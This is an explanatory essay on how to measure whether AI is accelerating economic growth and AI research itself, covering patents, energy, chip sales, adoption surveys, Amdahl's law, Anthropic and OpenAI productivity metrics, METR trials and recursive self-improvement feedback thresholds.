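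AI makes the problem worse by making both kinds of document easier to write. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated from changes in vocabulary that people had used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. For example, a field might publish 100 papers a year, ten of which report important discoveries. If AI doubles the number of papers but adds only one important discovery, the paper count rises by 100% but progress rises by only 10%.

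Counts of published papers and granted patents could also be too low. They might barely rise during a surge of invention if journals and patent offices can't find enough people to check submissions. Companies might also keep more inventions secret if they expect rivals' AI systems to copy them quickly.

Citations don't reliably solve this problem, because AI can write them too. AI-written citations would also undermine the estimates for the 1,757 technologies, which depend on citations keeping the same relationship to real improvement. Direct measurements, such as the energy a battery stores, would still work.

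### Energy, chips and robots

Physical resource use is harder to fake. World energy use grows around 2% a year, and the Stanford tracker shows no surge in American energy use. Full automation on a large scale would need many more factories, robots and data centres, so a long period of explosive growth would probably show up in energy statistics.

However, energy use may not reflect large changes in what an economy produces. The United States uses about as much energy as it did in 2000, although its real GDP has grown by more than half. Electricity use can also rise because of a hot summer or a switch to electric cars. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. A 30% rise from that level in one year would add less than half a percentage point to growth in total electricity use. Figures for data centres alone would therefore show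 a change much sooner than national totals, but they would indicate only how much people were investing in computing.

Sales of AI chips react even sooner. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, though this remains one of the fastest-growing parts of the economy. Here too, the measured growth depends on the unit. When Epoch AI included memory and the connections between chips, which are important for running AI agents, it found that capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

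Robot statistics have a similar problem, because robots differ in how much work they do. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. Most are arms that repeat a few movements, and one capable humanoid might eventually replace several of them. To show whether the economy is approaching self-reproduction, statisticians would also need to record how many hours of human work go into each new robot, including its parts. If that number fell towards zero while production rose, it would be strong evidence for the mechanism in the explosive growth models.

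### From invention to wide use

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This lag covers only the time until a technology reaches a country, and it can take decades longer for most people or firms there to use it.

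AI is spreading much faster than that. About three years after ChatGPT's release, 18% of American firms in the Census Bureau's survey used AI. The Bureau had just broadened its question from using AI to produce goods and services to using it for any business purpose. The share under the old question had been about 10%, so comparing the two figures would suggest a surge in adoption that didn't happen. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 workers, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

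Adoption of any technology normally speeds up and then slows down. Suppose 18% of firms use AI and the ratio of users to non-users doubles every year. The share rises to 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%, so the yearly gain grows for three years and then shrinks. Neither the growth nor the shrinkage would show how fast AI was improving. A survey that counts the share of firms using AI also treats a firm that uses it to draft one email a week the same as a firm that has automated its accounts. Hours of work done with AI would be a better measure, but companies rarely record them.

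### Which measures would change first

Developers would probably notice an acceleration in AI first, followed by buyers of AI services and chips. Most other measures depend on firms reorganising or building something, which takes longer. For example, a large data centre takes about two years to build.

| Measure | When it would respond | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and prices | Within months | Progress limited to AI, or training for the tests |
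| Chip sales and data-centre electricity | Within a year or two | An investment boom that later disappoints |
| Share of firms using AI | Within a few years | Ordinary spread of existing AI |
| Patents and papers | Hard to predict | Cheaper writing |
| Total energy use and robot numbers | After years of construction | Weather, electric cars, or automation in one industry |
| Improvement rates of unrelated technologies | After new designs reach the market | A lucky breakthrough in one field |

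The early measures can therefore rise most easily without a general acceleration. AI could become 13 times cheaper every year while batteries, drugs and building methods kept improving at their old pace, just as they did during sixty years of falling computing prices.

A simultaneous speed-up in many unrelated technologies would be much harder to explain by anything other than AI. It would also be easy to see if it were as large as some forecasts imply. Battery prices have fallen 14% a year since 1991. If ten years of that decline happened every year, prices would fall 77% a year, and a $10,000 battery would cost about $500 after two years.

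## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Models of explosive growth often start with AI improving AI, as in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. AI companies also get new AI systems first and employ people who know how to use them, so research should speed up at those companies before the effects reach battery technology or GDP.

The most important quantity is the AI research speed-up, or how many times faster AI progresses than it would if AI systems did none of the research. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require watching the same company work without AI. Companies instead publish figures that are easier to collect, such as how much code AI writes, and these can be much larger than the speed-up.

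### From the share of work to the speed of progress

Four quantities are easy to confuse: the share of work that AI does, the time it saves on a task, the rise in a team's output, and the speed-up of progress itself. Suppose AI writes 90% of a research team's code. People still have to explain what they want and check the results, so coding still takes half as long as before. If coding used to take up 40% of their time, they can now do a week's work in four days, and their output rises 25%. But progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which hasn't changed. If labour and computing power each have a weight of one half, progress speeds up by only 12% (1.25⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.12).

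| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 90% |
| Time saved on coding | 50% |
| Rise in the team's output | 25% |
| Speed-up of progress | 12% |

The share of work done by AI is especially misleading when AI does things that nobody would have done otherwise. If a team completes 100 tasks a month and AI adds 400 minor ones, AI does 80% of the tasks, but people work no faster than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026, the company's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of anyone's time, because Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to the job.

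### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a ten-week project instantaneous, but people must still do the other 20% one step after another. The project now takes two weeks, so it is five times faster, and no further improvement in the automated part can make it faster than that. In general, if AI does a share s of the work k times faster,

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

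Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With k infinite, it is the same as the weak-links formula with σ near zero.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The last few percentage points of automation matter most. Going from 80% to 95% of the work automated raises the maximum speedup from 5x to 20x, a bigger increase than the first 80% gave. Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

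Companies can partly get around the limit by running many projects at once. If the remaining 20% is time spent waiting for experiments, a company with enough computers can finish more than five times as many projects, though each one still takes two weeks. This helps less when each experiment depends on the results of the last. Duplicated work also reduces the benefit. If λ in the research equation is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as much progress.

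Experiments also need chips, and researchers at Epoch AI, among others, argue that a shortage of computing power could hold back automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

### Anthropic's measurements

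By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Together, the two figures imply that the code not credited to Claude could be up to 1.6 times what an engineer wrote in 2024 (20% of eight). People are probably not typing more than they did before AI, and one employee had written no code for about five months. More likely, Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's code and include files that other software generates automatically. Claude's true share may therefore be higher than 80%, but the discrepancy also shows that lines of code are only a rough measure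 of anyone's work.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with its newest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty judging their own productivity. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

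Anthropic also measures how independently AI works. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of R&D work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

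The index has two main weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to rate tasks from internal messages and documents, so any bias in those models affects the result. The index also counts how many tasks reach AL4, which can make progress look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement in Claude could have moved them all up to it. Reaching AL4 also doesn't necessarily save time, since a person may spend as long supervising a task from start to finish as helping with each step.

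Anthropic's tests of research skill are more direct, but they cover narrow problems. In one test, Claude speeds up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code is.

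METR ran a similar test on code with much less room for improvement. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had together produced a 33-fold speed-up. METR gave six AI models highly optimised code from the contest and a budget of up to $10,000 each. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, and had spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

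*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. The robot might pick most of the apples in the first hour and then stop being useful. If AI works the same way, its early results are weak evidence of how far it can take research by itself.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test than making code faster. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, acted as judge. It preferred the AI's choice to the researcher's 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the AI's choice only about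 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the AI would make the better choice in about 42% of cases, so researchers who always followed its advice would do worse than they do now.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

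The definition describes an ability, so meeting it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research has become. It also doesn't specify how reliable the system must be. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

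By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent might do a day's work in ten minutes or spend eight hours on an approach that fails. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would be about $150,000 over 250 workdays. This suggests that researchers find agents valuable, though OpenAI can supply them for less than it charges customers.

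The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so AI agents may account for only part of the rise. It expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. High-level planning was still a tiny part of its agents' work.

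### Evidence from software developers

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems by comparing work with and without AI. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had reduced it by 20%. The trial used early 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about today's, but the developers' wrong estimates are a good reason to distrust surveys.

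METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would help most. This probably made the estimated benefit too small, and it is making the experiment hard to run.

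In a later METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is much higher, possibly because they had better models, did work better suited to AI or were more optimistic.

AI also increases the number of finished products less than it increases the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At those figures, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may improve the releases, but much of it probably comes from failed attempts or projects that other bottlenecks are delaying.

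These studies mostly cover work on ordinary software, not research on new AI models. AI companies might gain more, because their staff have better models and can adapt their tools. But they might gain less, because research depends on experiments whose results nobody knows in advance.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

People often describe AI improving AI as "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about what the term covers. METR explains in a note on the Cunningham paper that some people use it for any feedback from AI to its own development, some only for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, and some for fully autonomous AI development. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

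To find the condition for this, they multiply the strengths of three links:

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, so 1% more effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For AI progress to sustain itself, that gain must raise research effort by at least another 1%, which works out to about 15% more effort per ECI point.

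The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI didn't clearly benefit engineers. If Anthropic's researchers had become four times as productive since then, the gain would be 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Each 1% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, until the feedback died out at a total of about 2.3%, including the original 1%.

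This conclusion depends on uncertain inputs, and some alternative values would reverse it. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that is right and research effort grew at the same rate as before, the threshold would fall from 15% per point to 7%, which is below the current 9%. But if productivity has actually only doubled since early 2025, AI has added about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. Human labour is also only one part of research effort, so even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would overstate the effect on research as a whole.

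The recent gain per ECI point could also be higher than the 9% average. If the first eight points had no effect and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if the threshold is crossed, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose a training process has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that step's computing power to zero would halve the total, and further progress would depend on the other step. AI might also improve fastest at tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, without getting much better at most other work. In that case, AI research could accelerate without much effect on economic growth.

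The pace of AI progress alone isn't enough to tell whether the feedback is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this feedback with a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. When the number is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, but this can begin before anyone can see an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid with a number below one, for instance because companies are buying many more chips.

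### Whether progress has already doubled

Anthropic has a formal test for what it calls dramatic acceleration. As summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the test requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from growth in computing power or other inputs.

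Anthropic's test is demanding because growth in training compute already drives much of the progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training runs use 4.5 times as much computing power, algorithms account for about 42% of the combined growth. To double the overall rate of progress without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast. In the feedback calculation, that happens when each 1% improvement leads to a further 0.7% improvement. Progress could therefore meet Anthropic's test while the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

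In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In early November, the company warned in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic already has. METR had just published an assessment of Anthropic, but she did not work on it and saw only the public version.

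She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The feedback calculation is meant to establish whether it does compound. A doubling of the pace does not settle that question, but it would still be faster than most forecasters expected. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029.

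The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026) that the pace of AI progress has not kept rising. Epoch AI's index offers some support for this. It rose about 14 points a year after September 2024, while Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. If AI had greatly accelerated research, one might expect the index to rise faster over time.

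Yet progress might have slowed without AI, because improvements get harder to find. Suppose the index's rise would have slowed from 14 points a year to 10 without AI, but AI kept it at 14. AI would then have sped up research by a factor of 1.4, although the graph would be a straight line. Time horizons also show a different trend from the index, because they have recently doubled faster than they used to. Public scores can't show an acceleration in models that companies haven't released.

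### What an independent measure would need

Anthropic's test compares progress with an earlier period, while its August statement compared it with what would happen without AI, and the two comparisons can give different answers. If progress rises from 10 points a year to 18, it is 1.8 times as fast as before. But if it would have slowed to 8 points without AI, then AI made it 2.25 times as fast, and if more computing power would have raised it to 12 anyway, AI made it only 1.5 times as fast. Companies would have to agree on which comparison to report, and on what counts as progress, before anyone could compare their figures.

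A baseline without AI is getting harder to obtain because developers avoid working without it. Comparing a new model with the previous one would be more practical. A company could randomly assign teams to one of the two models and measure how much they achieved. This would directly estimate the effect per ECI point that Cunningham and colleagues need. However, if output typically varied by 50% between teams, the company would need about 175 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% difference. Randomising individual tasks would give a larger sample, but would miss bottlenecks that affect a whole project.

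Cunningham and colleagues also suggest experiments that vary how much labour and computing power teams receive, to find out how easily one can replace the other. These experiments would be expensive, so a cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also suggest collecting data on how research budgets are divided between staff, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public figures for spending on agents, although OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

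Outside researchers would also need access to a company's records, since a company can choose which figures to publish. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of such access. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that might help competitors. METR had the right to disclose this removal and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what it meant, because much of it had several plausible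 interpretations.
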